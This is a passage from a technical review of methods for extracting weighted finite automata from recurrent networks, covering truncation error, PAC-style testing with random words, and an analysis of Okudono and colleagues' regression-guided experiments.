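| 2 | 0.26 | 0.255 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.125 |
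| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.005 |
| 368 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 3.27 |

The two-state WFA matches the network's outputs exactly on the four shortest words but is useless on very long ones. Every solution of the recurrence combines powers of the two roots of x² = −0.5x + 0.51, which are about 0.507 and −1.007. The WFA's output on a word of n letters is therefore about 0.9956 · 0.507ⁿ + 0.0044 · (−1.007)ⁿ. The second term is small at first, but its size grows by about 0.7% with every letter, so it eventually dominates the output.

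The coefficient −0.5 is the ratio of two errors and is unrelated to halving. Subtracting half the row of ε from the row of a should leave (0, 0), but it leaves (0, 0.01), which is entirely error. The row of aa is (0.26, 0.125), and subtracting 0.26 times the row of ε leaves (0, −0.005), which is also entirely error. Dividing −0.005 by 0.01 gives the coefficient.

A more accurate network would have the same problem if its output on aa were 0.25 + δ for any positive δ. The remainders would be (0, δ) and (0, −δ/2), their ratio would still be −0.5, and the second root would be about −1 − 2δ/3. The error would start smaller and grow more slowly, but it would still grow. If the network had returned 0.24, the root would have been about −0.993 and the error would have shrunk as words got longer. Whether the automaton fails on long words depends on the sign of an error that may be too small to notice.

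Okudono and colleagues warn that a small τ can cause this problem, overfitting on short words and huge errors on long ones. The equivalence query is unlikely to detect it. The two-state WFA stays within 0.008 of the network on words of up to 20 letters, and with an error tolerance of 0.05, the shortest counterexample has 368 letters.

Truncation removes superfluous states, but it can't correct small errors in the states that remain. In the three-state WFA that Okudono and colleagues extracted from the parentheses network, a digit should leave all weights unchanged, but in the published matrices one of the ten digits multiplies the weight for an open parenthesis by 1.0019. For a pair of parentheses around 18 copies of this digit, the WFA returns 0.517 instead of 0.5. For 1,000 copies it returns about 3.4, although the function the network was trained on never exceeds 1. A larger τ would not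 help, because the WFA needs this state to recognise parentheses.

### When a small singular value matters

A small singular value can come from the function itself rather than from noise. Suppose another network computes 0.5ʲ + 0.001 · 2ʲ exactly, so its first outputs are 1.001, 0.502, 0.254 and 0.133. The 2 × 2 block has singular values of about 1.253 and 0.0018. The second is smaller than the 0.008 that came from the wrong output on aa, but it is due to the term 0.001 · 2ʲ. That term is larger than 0.5ʲ from five letters onwards, and on the word of ten letters it accounts for 1.024 of the output of 1.025.

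No single value of τ works for both networks, because it would have to discard 0.008 in one and keep 0.0018 in the other. Finding out which small values matter requires longer words, which the learner gets from counterexamples.

Balle and Mohri prove that in exact learning, once a counterexample's suffixes are in the table, the next WFA gives the right output on it. Truncation removes this guarantee. If the new information adds only a singular value below τ, the algorithm discards it, and the next WFA may be as wrong on the counterexample as the last one.

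### Shrinking τ

Algorithm 2 of Okudono and colleagues uses this failure to adjust τ. It begins with a large τ and a decay rate r between 0 and 1:

1. Build a WFA from the network's output on ε.
2. Make an equivalence query, which runs the search guided by hidden states. If the answer is "equivalent", return the WFA.
3. If the answer is a new counterexample, add it to the data and rebuild the WFA with the current τ.
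4. If it is the same counterexample as last time, multiply τ by r.
5. Return to step 2.

If the same word is returned again, the WFA is still wrong on it by at least e, even though the word is already in the data. The algorithm then treats τ as too large.

For example, take the network that returns 0.5ʲ + 0.001 · 2ʲ on a word of j letters, with τ = 0.1, r = 0.5 and e = 0.05, and a table whose rows and columns are ε and a. Only one singular value exceeds τ, so the first WFA has one state. Its shortest counterexample is the word of six letters, on which the network returns 0.080 and the WFA returns 0.016.

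Adding the suffixes of this word extends the table to seven columns. The second singular value rises from 0.0018 to 0.097, because the table now includes words on which the growing part matters. But 0.097 is still below the threshold τ = 0.1, so the next WFA also has one state. It returns 0.022 on the same word, so the word is again a counterexample. The algorithm then halves τ to 0.05, so it keeps both singular values. The resulting two-state WFA is correct on words of every length.

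With the same seven columns, the second singular value of the network that errs on aa rises only from 0.0080 to 0.0096. Using longer words has made the two cases distinguishable, so a τ of 0.05 now gives the correct result for both.

This separation is less clear if the network errs on many words. Errors of up to 0.01 in every entry can change a singular value by up to 0.02 in a 2 × 2 block, but by up to 0.2 in a 20 × 20 block. The table grows during extraction while τ can only shrink, so the algorithm becomes more likely to create states from noise. A single persistent counterexample lowers τ for the whole table, even if it comes from an isolated error by the network.

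This may be one reason why the extracted WFAs were larger than the ones used to train the networks. Okudono and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of randomly generated WFAs. When the original WFAs had 20 states and 15 symbols, the extracted ones had 38.2 states on average. Some of the extra states may reflect what the networks compute, since a trained network is not an exact copy of the original WFA.

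The published pseudocode rebuilds the WFA only after a new counterexample, not after reducing τ. As written, the next query after a reduction would examine the same WFA, and a deterministic search would return the same word forever. Presumably the algorithm is meant to rebuild the WFA in both cases, as the example above assumes. The test for repetition can also fail, because it compares each counterexample only with the one before it. If the search alternated between two words that truncation ignores, τ would never shrink.

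### Error bounds and their assumptions

Several published results bound the error from noise or truncation, but none covers this procedure. Balle and Mohri's survey gives a bound for noisy blocks. If the algorithm keeps exactly as many singular values as the rank of the correct block, the errors in α, β and the symbol matrices shrink at least in proportion to the noise as the noise approaches 0. The number of states has to be right because, in the example, using two states instead of one leaves the coefficient −0.5 however small the error on aa becomes. Even with the right number, the bound applies only to errors in the weights, and the effect of a small error in a weight can still grow with the length of the word.

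A second theorem in the survey does limit errors in the output, for a WFA that defines a probability distribution and is learned from random words drawn from that distribution. With high probability, the absolute errors on all words of up to L letters add up to less than a chosen amount. The number of samples needed is polynomial in L and in 1/s, where s is the smallest nonzero singular value of the correct block. The learner must know the correct number of states and use a block whose rank equals that of the whole Hankel matrix. For a network, we don't know the number of states or whether a block has the required rank, and there may be no correct number of states.

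Almost all statistical guarantees for such spectral methods assume that a WFA generated the data, as Balle and Mohri (2015) observe in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Weighted Automata*. That paper derives bounds without this assumption for several classes of WFAs. *Spectral Learning of General Weighted Automata via Constrained Matrix Completion*, also by Balle and Mohri, allows words from an arbitrary distribution and fills in missing entries of the Hankel matrix before applying the SVD. A learner that can query a network has no missing entries, but its words are not a random sample, because the search chooses them.

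*Singular Value Automata and Approximate Minimization* (Balle, Panangaden and Precup, 2017) gives a method for reducing a WFA that is already known. The method converts a minimal WFA into a form whose states correspond to the singular values of the infinite Hankel matrix, then deletes the states with the smallest values. The squared errors, summed over words of any length, are at most the sum of the squares of the deleted singular values. The usual theory of the SVD is not enough to prove this, because truncating the SVD of a Hankel matrix generally gives a matrix that is not Hankel and so does not represent any function on words.

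The theorem requires the original WFA's squared outputs to have a finite sum over all words. The two-state WFA with the root −1.007 fails this condition, so the bound can't be used to repair it afterwards. Such a bound also covers only the distance between two automata, not the distance from either one to the network.

Lacroce, Balle and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata*, find the best k-state approximation of a WFA over a one-letter alphabet. They measure the error by the largest singular value of the difference between the two Hankel matrices, and the smallest achievable error equals the (k+1)-th largest singular value of the original Hankel matrix. No single output changes by more than this amount. They too start from a known WFA, and they require all eigenvalues of its symbol matrix to be smaller than 1 in absolute value, which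 excludes growth like that in the example.

Choosing the number of states for convenience can make the automaton less accurate. According to *Spectral M-estimation with Applications to Hidden Markov Models* (2016), Kulesza and colleagues showed in 2014 that simply truncating a model to a desired rank can lead to poor predictions.

*Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (2021) gives the bound closest to extraction from a network. It applies to a language model over a one-letter alphabet that can be queried only on words of up to n letters. The best k-state WFA for these words has an error of at most σ + 2m, where σ is the error of the best k-state WFA for the whole model and m is the total probability of all longer words. If the word of j letters has probability 1/2ʲ⁺¹, then querying words of up to nine letters leaves m = 1/1,024 and adds at most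 about 0.002 to the error. The bound relies on the probabilities adding up to 1, which limits how much probability the model can give to words that were not queried. It does not apply to a network that returns a score for each word, because those scores have no such limit.

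## What the answer "equivalent" guarantees about the error

No published bound covers the way L* builds a WFA from a network's outputs, so any guarantee for the finished automaton must come from the equivalence query that accepted it. The possible guarantees depend on how we measure the error.

### Three measures of error

The largest difference is the greatest value of |f_R(w) − f_A(w)| over all words w. A bound on it holds for every word, including rare and very long ones. The violation rate is the share of words on which the two outputs differ by at least the tolerance e, and the mean squared error is the average of (f_R(w) − f_A(w))². Both depend on a probability distribution D, which determines how much each word counts.

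The table compares the three for automata from earlier examples. The tolerance is 0.1. To draw a word from D, we choose its length uniformly from 0 to 20 and then each letter uniformly.

| Network | Automaton | Largest difference | Violation rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves its output but stops at 0.2 | One-state WFA that keeps halving | 0.2 | 81% | 0.031 |
| Halves its output but returns 0.26 on aa | Two-state WFA that reproduces the 0.26 | unlimited | 0 | 0.00002 |
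| Returns 1 on one secret word of 20 letters (a or b), otherwise 0 | WFA that always returns 0 | 1 | 0.000005% | 0.00000005 |

By both averages the second automaton looks almost perfect, although its error grows without limit on longer words.

If the largest difference is below the tolerance e, the violation rate is 0 and the mean squared error is below e². Each violation adds at least e² to the sum of squared differences, so the violation rate is at most the mean squared error divided by e². For example, with a mean squared error of 0.0005 and a tolerance of 0.05, up to 20% of words could be violations. Neither the violation rate nor the mean squared error limits the largest difference, because the word that causes it may be arbitrarily rare.

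### What the search leaves open

When the regression search returns "equivalent", the difference was below e on every word it examined. This does not bound any of the three errors. In the first row of the table, the search with M = 1 accepted the WFA after examining only ε and a, and L* had queried no other words either, so the run would have been the same if the network had returned 1,000 on every longer word.

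Okudono and colleagues also used a length limit, which further weakens what the answer "equivalent" guarantees. Their search returns "equivalent" as soon as the candidate with the highest priority has more than L letters, even if shorter candidates are still in the queue. L is the greatest length that could occur in training, which was 20 in their experiments. They reason that if the most likely counterexample is too long to occur, the words that can occur are unlikely to be counterexamples. But the priority doesn't depend on how far apart the outputs are. On the doubling network with the letters a and b, the search would follow the run of a's to 21 letters and return "equivalent" without having tried ab.

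Marzouk and de la Higuera remark that "no theoretical guarantees were provided" for the regression method. Okudono and colleagues later measured the mean squared error of the automata they extracted, but they used a separate random sample, so this evidence doesn't come from the search.

### A condition that would cover every word

The abstraction function p could in principle support a bound on the largest difference. The following derivation is elementary and does not come from a published analysis of the method. Call a hidden state reachable if the network reaches it on some word, and suppose that four conditions hold:

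1. p is exact on the empty word, so p(δ_R(ε)) = δ_A(ε).
2. For every reachable hidden state h and every symbol σ, the vectors p(g_R(h, σ)) and p(h)A_σ are at most η apart. One step of the network, seen through p, then nearly matches one step of the WFA.
3. For every reachable h, the network's output β_R(h) differs from p(h) · β by at most ζ.
4. Every symbol matrix has norm at most ρ, with ρ < 1, so multiplying a vector by it leaves at most the fraction ρ of the vector's length.

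Let d_k be the largest distance between p(δ_R(w)) and δ_A(w) over all words w of k letters. The first condition gives d₀ = 0. If w leads the network to the hidden state h, the error after one more symbol has two parts:

p(δ_R(wσ)) − δ_A(wσ) = [p(g_R(h, σ)) − p(h)A_σ] + [p(h) − δ_A(w)]A_σ.

The first part is the new error of this step, at most η. The second is the old error, which the matrix has shrunk to at most ρ · d_k. Therefore d_{k+1} ≤ η + ρ · d_k, and adding up all the steps gives

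d_k ≤ η(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵏ⁻¹) ≤ η/(1 − ρ).

The final vector multiplies this distance by at most its own length ‖β‖, and the third condition adds ζ. So for every word w,

|f_R(w) − f_A(w)| ≤ ζ + ‖β‖η/(1 − ρ).

With a per-step error of η = 0.005, ρ = 0.9, ζ = 0.01 and ‖β‖ = 1, the bound is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. This exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, which would require η ≤ 0.004.

The bound can be tight. In the halving example, let p(h) = h. The network reaches only the hidden states 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2, and the WFA's one matrix is the number 0.5. The step error is 0 from the first two states. From 0.25 the network goes to 0.2 and the WFA to 0.125, an error of 0.075. From 0.2 the network stays at 0.2 while the WFA goes to 0.1, an error of 0.1. So η = 0.1, and the bound is 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, which is the value the gap approaches.

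The fourth condition is a severe restriction. If every matrix shrinks every vector, the WFA's output approaches 0 on long words, whatever they contain. With ρ = 0.9 and initial and final vectors of length 1, the output is below 0.00003 after 100 letters. A WFA that must retain information indefinitely cannot meet the condition, and neither can any DFA written as a WFA. In the WFA for parentheses, a digit should leave all weights unchanged, so ρ cannot be below 1. If word length is limited, the sum 1 + ρ + ρ² + … is finite even when ρ is 1 or more. With ρ = 1 and at most 20 letters, the other values above give a bound of 0.11.

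The second and third conditions are harder to check because they must hold for every reachable hidden state. In the halving example, a search with M = 1 visits only the hidden states 1 and 0.5. The estimate of η from these two states would be 0, and so would the bound, although the gap approaches 0.2. A larger sample can fail in the same way, because it will almost certainly miss a hidden state that the network reaches on only one long word, and the step error at that state can be any size. Covering all reachable states would mean reasoning about whole regions of the hidden-state space, which requires the network's weights. Even then, no method can compute the largest difference for every network, since equivalence is undecidable.

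A sample can show that large step errors are rare. If at each position at most 0.1% of random words take a step with an error above η, then at most 2% of random 20-letter words contain such a step. The bound holds for the rest if the other three conditions do. This limits the violation rate, but comparing outputs on random words measures that rate directly, without p or any condition on the matrices.

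### Random words in place of the teacher

Angluin's 1987 paper already proposed a substitute for a teacher who cannot compare languages exactly. The learner draws random words and accepts its hypothesis if it is right on all of them. The guarantee that this gives is "probably approximately correct", or PAC: with probability at least 1 − δ, the accepted automaton has an error rate of at most ε, where ε now stands for a rate and not for the empty word. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives the number of words to draw at the i-th equivalence query as

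rᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2),

rounded up to a whole number.

To see why this is enough, suppose that a hypothesis has an error rate above ε. One random word misses its errors with probability less than 1 − ε, and rᵢ independent words all miss them with probability less than

(1 − ε)^rᵢ ≤ exp(−ε · rᵢ) ≤ δ/2ⁱ.

A bad hypothesis therefore passes the first test with probability below δ/2, the second with probability below δ/4, and so on. These bounds add up to at most δ, so the chance that the run ends with a bad automaton is at most δ, however many queries L* makes.

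For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query needs 369 words, and each further query adds about 69. The tenth needs 993, which takes about half a minute at 30 milliseconds a word. If the sample size didn't grow, the guarantee would weaken with each query. A fixed sample of 300 words exposes a hypothesis with a 1% error rate about 95% of the time, but over ten such hypotheses the chance of accepting at least one is about 40%.

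The proof assumes that the words are drawn independently from D and that each word either is an error or is not. It does not depend on the kind of network or on its hidden states. For real-valued outputs, we can count a difference of at least e as an error, and the proof then gives a bound on the violation rate.

### When learning is cut short

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, used this test to extract DFAs from networks that accept or reject words. Their method treats the network strictly as a black box, using only its outputs. L* may never produce a DFA that passes the test, so their variant, Bounded-L*, stops when the DFA has too many states or when L* needs the network's output on a word that is too long. It then returns the last DFA produced.

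If that hypothesis passed its test, the PAC guarantee holds. Otherwise it disagreed with the network on some number k of the r words in the test. Mayr shows that this still yields a bound, though a weaker one. With confidence 1 − δ, the error rate is at most

ε* = (ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ))/(r − k),

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of r.

Mayr's proof has a gap because it considers the probability of exactly k disagreements. A guarantee needs the probability of k or fewer, since a sample with fewer disagreements would have made the DFA look even better. The formula still holds after this correction. If at most k of the r words are errors, then some group of r − k words contains none. There are C(r, k) groups of that size, and if the error rate were above ε*, each would be free of errors with probability at most exp(−ε*(r − k)). The probability of k or fewer disagreements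 is therefore at most the product of these two numbers, which is exactly δ.

The bound is conservative. With 5 disagreements in 993 words, an observed rate of 0.5%, it puts the error rate below 3.3% at 95% confidence, while an exact binomial calculation gives about 1.1%. The bound also doesn't converge to the true error rate as the sample grows. If 1% of the sampled words are errors, ε* approaches about 5.7%.

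Mayr tried the method on LSTMs trained with words from known automata. One of these networks had learned so little that it disagreed with its training automaton on 43% of test words. He ran Bounded-L* on it 20 times with ε = δ = 0.05 and a limit of ten states. Every run reached the state limit, but the resulting DFAs disagreed with the network on fewer than 5% of test words. A second LSTM, trained on different data from the same automaton, was harder to imitate. With membership queries limited to 12 letters, 20 runs produced 11 different DFAs with between 4 and 27 states. All had error rates above 5%, but none exceeded its ε*. The guarantee limits how often a DFA disagrees with the network, but DFAs that meet it can still differ considerably from one another.

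Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a larger sample size for the i-th query, (i/ε) ln(2/δ), which would raise the sample for the tenth query from 993 to 3,689 words. But the test sizes in their results fit the formula that gives the smaller sample. For a network that had learned balanced parentheses well, they could set ε as low as 0.00005. The last test then used about 203,000 words on average, and all five runs passed it.

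Learning was cut short for a network trained on the behaviour of a car's cruise control, because every DFA the researchers extracted from it exceeded the state limit. The average ε* was 5% when they asked for 1%, and 3% when they asked for 0.1%. A DFA with such a high ε* can be misleading. When they asked for 1%, three of the four completed DFAs broke a rule about braking. The researchers then drew two million random sequences and found none that broke the rule and was accepted by both the network and one of these three DFAs.

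### Searching first and testing afterwards

A search guided by hidden states may find rare disagreements that random words would miss, but it gives no error rate. It therefore makes sense to search first, then hold the WFA fixed and compare its outputs with the network's on fresh random words. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, a different kind of guided search found misclassified inputs faster than random sampling alone, which supports searching first.

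If 3,000 independently drawn words include no violations, the violation rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence, because a rate of 0.1% or more would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. Running the network on these words takes 90 seconds. The test also works when a time limit stopped the search, because it does not depend on how the WFA was produced.

A pass also limits the mean squared error if the outputs are bounded. Suppose the network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and we clip the WFA's outputs to the same range, which never moves them further from the network's. With e = 0.05, words within the tolerance contribute at most 0.0025 to the mean squared error and violations at most 0.001, so the total is at most 0.0035, though the largest difference is still unknown.

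If the test finds a violation, the word can go back to L* as a counterexample. The new WFA must then be tested on new words, because L* has used the old sample to improve it. Anyone who intends to repeat the test until a WFA passes should use the growing sample sizes from the start. For a rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, these are 3,689 words for the first test and 4,383 for the second. Only the random tests count towards i, not the searches between them. The alternative is to stop and report the result. For example, three violations in 3,000 words put the rate below about 0.26%.

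The test's calculation does not apply to the words that the search has already examined, even if it has examined 3,000 without finding a violation. The search stops at its first violation, so an answer of "equivalent" always means that it found none, whatever the true rate of violations. The words are also not independent draws from D, because each extends an earlier one and the search selects it using the hidden states reached earlier. Under the uniform distribution on words of up to 20 letters over 15 symbols, 93% of words have exactly 20 letters, while a search that starts from the empty word may examine hardly any of that length.

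da Silva and Yovine, who use the same sample sizes for trees instead of words, make this point about a statistic of their own. They count how often a model accepts badly nested words that the learner happens to try. They warn that this rate gives no PAC bound, which would need a separate sampler that ignores the learner's choices. For the same reason, the fresh sample should not leave out words that the search has examined. Leaving them out would change the distribution.

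### The bound belongs to one distribution

A PAC guarantee can be given for any distribution, but it covers only words drawn from the distribution D that supplied the test words. For example, a WFA extracted from a perfectly trained parentheses network might be right up to depth three but return 0 on balanced words with deeper nesting. If D draws 20 symbols at random from the two parentheses and ten digits, only about 0.004% of words are balanced and nested more than three deep. The WFA would then pass the test with 3,000 words about nine times in ten, but it would be wrong on every arithmetic expression with four levels of parentheses.

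Mayr and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, a network that classifies server logs as normal or abnormal. On a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, it never classified an abnormal log as normal. The researchers then used L* with random words to look for sequences that the network classifies as normal even though they contain one of 12 symbols that had appeared only in abnormal logs. Every run found such sequences, the first within seconds on average. This doesn't contradict the test result, which applies to the kind of logs in the test set and not to random sequences.

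The best choice of D is therefore the distribution of the inputs that the network will receive in use, for example a random sample of past inputs. If that distribution is not available, the violation rate in use is still at most c times the rate under D, provided that no word is more than c times as likely in use as under D. With c = 10, a bound of 0.1% under D becomes a bound of 1% in use. If the network will receive words that D never produces, no such c exists, and the test gives no bound for those words.

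## How accurate the extracted automata were in experiments

In 2019, Okudono and colleagues tested the regression method on networks they had trained to imitate randomly generated WFAs. The WFAs had 10 to 20 states and alphabets of 4 to 15 letters, with five WFAs for each of eight combinations of state count and alphabet size. For each WFA, they trained an LSTM with two layers of 50 units on the WFA's outputs for 9,000 random words of up to 20 letters. They then extracted a new WFA from each network and measured the mean squared error between its outputs and the network's on other words from the same distribution. The error tolerance e was 0.05, the length limit L was 20, and each extraction could run for at most 10,000 seconds.

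The baseline used the same learner, L* for weighted finite automata (WFAs), but searched for counterexamples breadth-first. This search needs only the network's outputs, while the regression search also uses the hidden state. If the last counterexample was the i-th word in breadth-first order, the next search was limited to the first i + n words, where the budget n ranged from 500 to 5,000. If the search found no counterexample, the baseline accepted the WFA.

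### Uniformly sampled training words

In the first experiment, the training words came from the uniform distribution. These are the averages over all eight combinations:

| Search for counterexamples | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁴) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, M = 2 | 5.45 | 6,625 |
| Regression, M = 5 | 4.40 | 6,394 |
| Breadth-first, budget 500 | 15.9 | 1,778 |
| Breadth-first, budget 1,000 | 8.92 | 3,107 |
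| Breadth-first, budget 2,000 | 6.04 | 4,110 |
| Breadth-first, budget 3,000 | 5.25 | 5,078 |
| Breadth-first, budget 5,000 | 4.21 | 6,549 |

Regression with M = 5 was much more accurate than a short breadth-first search, but took more than three times as long. A breadth-first search that ran for about as long was just as accurate. The difference between their errors, 4.40 and 4.21, is too small to matter because individual results vary much more than that. For networks with ten symbols and original automata of 20 states, doubling the breadth-first budget from 500 to 1,000 raised the error from 6.24 to 10.1. Each figure is an average over only five networks, and the paper gives no standard deviations.

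The averages hide a difference between small and large alphabets. For originals with ten states, the errors (again × 10⁻⁴) and times were:

| Symbols | Regression, M = 5 | Breadth-first, 3,000 | Breadth-first, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.39 in 338 s | 4.07 in 716 s | 2.33 in 1,390 s |
| 6 | 2.54 in 1,302 s | 3.15 in 1,410 s | 2.28 in 2,480 s |
| 10 | 4.46 in 5,311 s | 4.55 in 3,638 s | 3.55 in 5,571 s |
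| 15 | 5.52 in 10,000 s | 5.98 in 8,911 s | 6.17 in 8,979 s |

With four symbols, regression matched the accuracy of the longest breadth-first search in a quarter of the time. But a breadth-first search with a budget of 3,000 was as accurate as regression and faster when there were ten symbols.

In the table, all five regression runs with 15 symbols reached the time limit. Runs took 9,981 seconds on average when the original automaton had 15 states. In most of these runs, the search never returned "equivalent", so the errors are those of the WFA that L* had built when time ran out.

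M = 2 did about as well as M = 5 on alphabets of up to ten symbols but worse on alphabets of 15, where its errors were between 7.34 and 9.16. Okudono and colleagues suspect that such a small M stops the search too early when there are many words to try. They found that longer extractions were generally more accurate, whichever search was used. Their explanation is that under uniform sampling, every word gives useful information about the network, so the number of counterexamples matters more than how well the search chooses them.

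Random WFAs may also be unusually easy targets for a search through short words. For a random WFA with ten states and 15 symbols, the block of the Hankel matrix whose rows and columns are ε and the 15 single letters will almost always have rank ten, so words of up to three letters determine the whole WFA. A budget of 5,000 words covers all 3,616 of them. A trained network is not an exact copy of its original WFA, but if it is close, there is little need for a guided search. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about networks with rare or late disagreements, which are the main reason for using the hidden state.

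### How small is the error?

A mean squared error of 4.40 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.02 between the outputs of the network and the WFA. Okudono and colleagues consider this small because they normalised the outputs of the original WFAs to lie between 0 and 1. Whether the error is small also depends on how much the outputs vary, and they do not report the variance.

The variance of the outputs equals the mean squared error of the simplest possible baseline, which always predicts the average output. If the outputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this baseline would have an error of about 830 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 190 times that of the extracted WFAs. If the outputs had a standard deviation of 0.02, the baseline's error would be 4 × 10⁻⁴, slightly less than that of the extracted WFAs.

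The second case is plausible. A simple way to keep a WFA's outputs between 0 and 1 is to use non-negative weights, make the initial vector and every matrix row add up to 1, and choose final weights between 0 and 1. Each output is then a weighted average of the final weights. If the weights are otherwise uniformly random, most of the differences average out, and a rough calculation gives the outputs on long words a standard deviation of about 0.17/n, where n is the number of states. With ten states, that is 0.017, and a constant prediction would have an error of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. The paper doesn't specify which normalisation it used, so this calculation only shows that the reported errors cannot be interpreted without the variance of the outputs.

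The paper also doesn't report how closely the networks matched their original WFAs. A network that has learned little may have nearly constant outputs, which would make it easy to imitate.

### Restricted training words

Real training data rarely cover all possible words. In a second experiment, Okudono and colleagues therefore used only training words in which each letter appears in a single unbroken run. This rule allows aabccc but not aaba, where a returns after b. The test words followed the same rule, but the searches could still try any word.

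Okudono and colleagues report that M = 2 was clearly the most accurate method in this experiment. However, its lead depends on a single combination, 15 symbols with 20 states. Over the other seven, the average error was 6.22 × 10⁻⁴ for M = 2, 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ for M = 5 and 6.09 × 10⁻⁴ for breadth-first search with a budget of 5,000. M = 2 and this breadth-first search also took almost the same time, about 5,200 seconds on average. Compared with breadth-first search with a budget of 3,000, M = 2 had a 17% smaller error but took 20% longer.

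The proposed explanation is that the network behaves unpredictably on words excluded from its training data. If the search returns such a word as a counterexample, L* changes the WFA to reproduce behaviour that does not matter for permitted words. A small M limits how many of these excluded words the search examines.

The results don't clearly support this explanation, though it is plausible. M = 2 did better than M = 5 in only four of the seven combinations. With four symbols, 87% of all six-letter words break the rule, compared with 49% for 15 symbols, so a small M should help most with the smallest alphabet. But with four symbols, the error was slightly larger for M = 2 (7.73 × 10⁻⁴) than for M = 5 (7.07 × 10⁻⁴). A small M also reduces the number of permitted words that the search examines. A better test would count the forbidden words among the counterexamples, or prevent the search from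 returning them.

### An earlier experiment with 90 networks

In June 2019, Okudono and colleagues presented results for an earlier version of the method, which used breadth-first order together with regression and M = 5. They trained 90 networks on random WFAs with 10 to 30 states and 10 to 50 symbols. The baseline searched breadth-first without regression and accepted a WFA after 1,000 words in a row without a counterexample. For each network, they measured how many of 1,000 random words had outputs less than 0.05 apart:

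| | Regression, M = 5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Words within 0.05 | 81.9% | 74.1% |
| Standard deviation across networks | 18.8 points | 22.9 points |
| Average time | 8,805 s | 6,277 s |

Regression was more accurate on 59 of the 90 networks. If both methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to regression would occur about 0.2% of the time. But regression also took longer on 80 networks, and 40% longer on average. In the later experiment, Okudono and colleagues varied how long the baseline breadth-first search could run, and with more time it matched regression. The earlier experiment did not include this comparison, so regression's eight-point gain there could be due to the extra time.

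On average, 18% of words still violated the tolerance the search was supposed to enforce. Many extractions probably ended at the time limit, since the average extraction time was close to it. The standard deviations were large, so some of the WFAs were much less accurate than the average. Okudono and colleagues left the question of why to future work.

### Nested parentheses

A network trained on random WFAs should be easy to approximate with a WFA. Okudono and colleagues used the parentheses network as a harder test. They trained it to give balanced words of nesting depth N the value 1 − (1/2)ᴺ and all other words 0. No WFA computes this function for every depth. They generated 5,000 random balanced words and another 5,000 that they altered by duplicating, deleting or swapping symbols, which usually made them unbalanced. They trained the network on 9,000 of these words.

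With M = 5, the method extracted a three-state WFA that recognises balanced words up to depth one, and with M = 15, a six-state WFA that recognises them up to depth two. A diagram that omits the negligible weights shows how these automata work. Each further level of nesting leads to another state, and the ten digits have nearly the same effect as one another. These two automata are the paper's best evidence that an extracted WFA can help people understand a network.

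However, the two WFAs are poor approximations. In the three-state WFA, two opening parentheses in a row set all weights to practically 0, so the output stays there whatever follows. The correct value for (()) is 0.75. Of the 42 ways to balance five pairs of parentheses, 41 contain two opening parentheses in a row, and 16 have depth two or less. With ten pairs, only 512 of 16,796 arrangements have depth two or less. Okudono and colleagues report no mean squared error for this experiment.

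The word (()) also shows how much the search with M = 5 can miss. The six-state WFA, which L* built from the same network's outputs, recognises depth two, so the network evidently does too. The word is therefore almost certainly a counterexample to the three-state WFA, with a difference about 15 times the tolerance. With 12 symbols, there are only 22,621 words of up to four letters, and running the network on all of them would take about 11 minutes at 30 milliseconds each. The paper does not report a result for the breadth-first baseline on this network.

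A likely reason is that the nearness relation ignores the only state with a non-negligible weight after a word with an opening parenthesis, so the search treats such a word like one that can never be balanced. A larger M makes the search continue longer anyway.

The six-state WFA is more accurate on nested words but less stable on long ones. Digits should have no effect, but each one multiplies one of the six weights by between 1.012 and 1.015, so that weight grows by about 30% after 20 digits.

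### Size and speed

The extracted WFAs usually had a few times as many states as the originals, though they averaged only 38.2 states when the originals had 20 states and 15 symbols. A 38-state WFA over 15 symbols has about 21,700 weights. That is only about a third fewer than the roughly 33,000 parameters in a two-layer LSTM with 50 units per layer, if each symbol enters as a vector with a single 1. Nobody could understand a WFA of this size by reading it, as they could with the parentheses automaton.

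The extracted WFAs run about 1,300 times faster than the networks, taking 0.023 milliseconds per word compared with 30. The earlier experiment gave similar figures, with 0.028 milliseconds per word for the WFAs and 32 for the networks.

The simpler arithmetic accounts for only part of this difference. For each letter, a 38-state WFA needs about 1,400 multiplications and the LSTM about 33,000, which is 23 times as many. The rest must come from how the models ran. The WFAs ran on an ordinary processor, while the networks used TensorFlow on a graphics processor, which can be inefficient for such small models when they process one letter at a time. An optimised network implementation might remove much of the difference.

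### Later comparisons

No later study appears to have rerun the regression method or compared another method with it. On their conference poster, Okudono and colleagues described it as a heuristic that is not guaranteed to be better than the alternatives. They tested it on only one network architecture and only with artificial data.

*Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs neither L* nor equivalence queries. It records a network's hidden states on a set of inputs, groups similar ones into clusters and estimates the WFA's weights from how often each symbol leads from one cluster to another. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the L* method for deterministic weighted automata by Weiss and colleagues, not with the regression method. On ten sequence-prediction tasks with alphabets of 4 to 60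 symbols, the basic version of their method took 54 seconds on average, compared with 427 for the L* method. These times are not comparable with those of Okudono and colleagues, who used different networks and tasks, but the largest alphabet is four times the maximum of 15 symbols that the regression method could handle.

Zhang and colleagues argue that methods based on L* are usually limited to small synthetic tasks, and the experiments with regression used tasks of this kind. In a 2025 proposal that is still untested, Wickramasinghe and colleagues cite the regression method as earlier work and describe L*-style extraction of WFAs from recurrent networks as still "relatively underexplored".

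## Methods that use only the network's outputs
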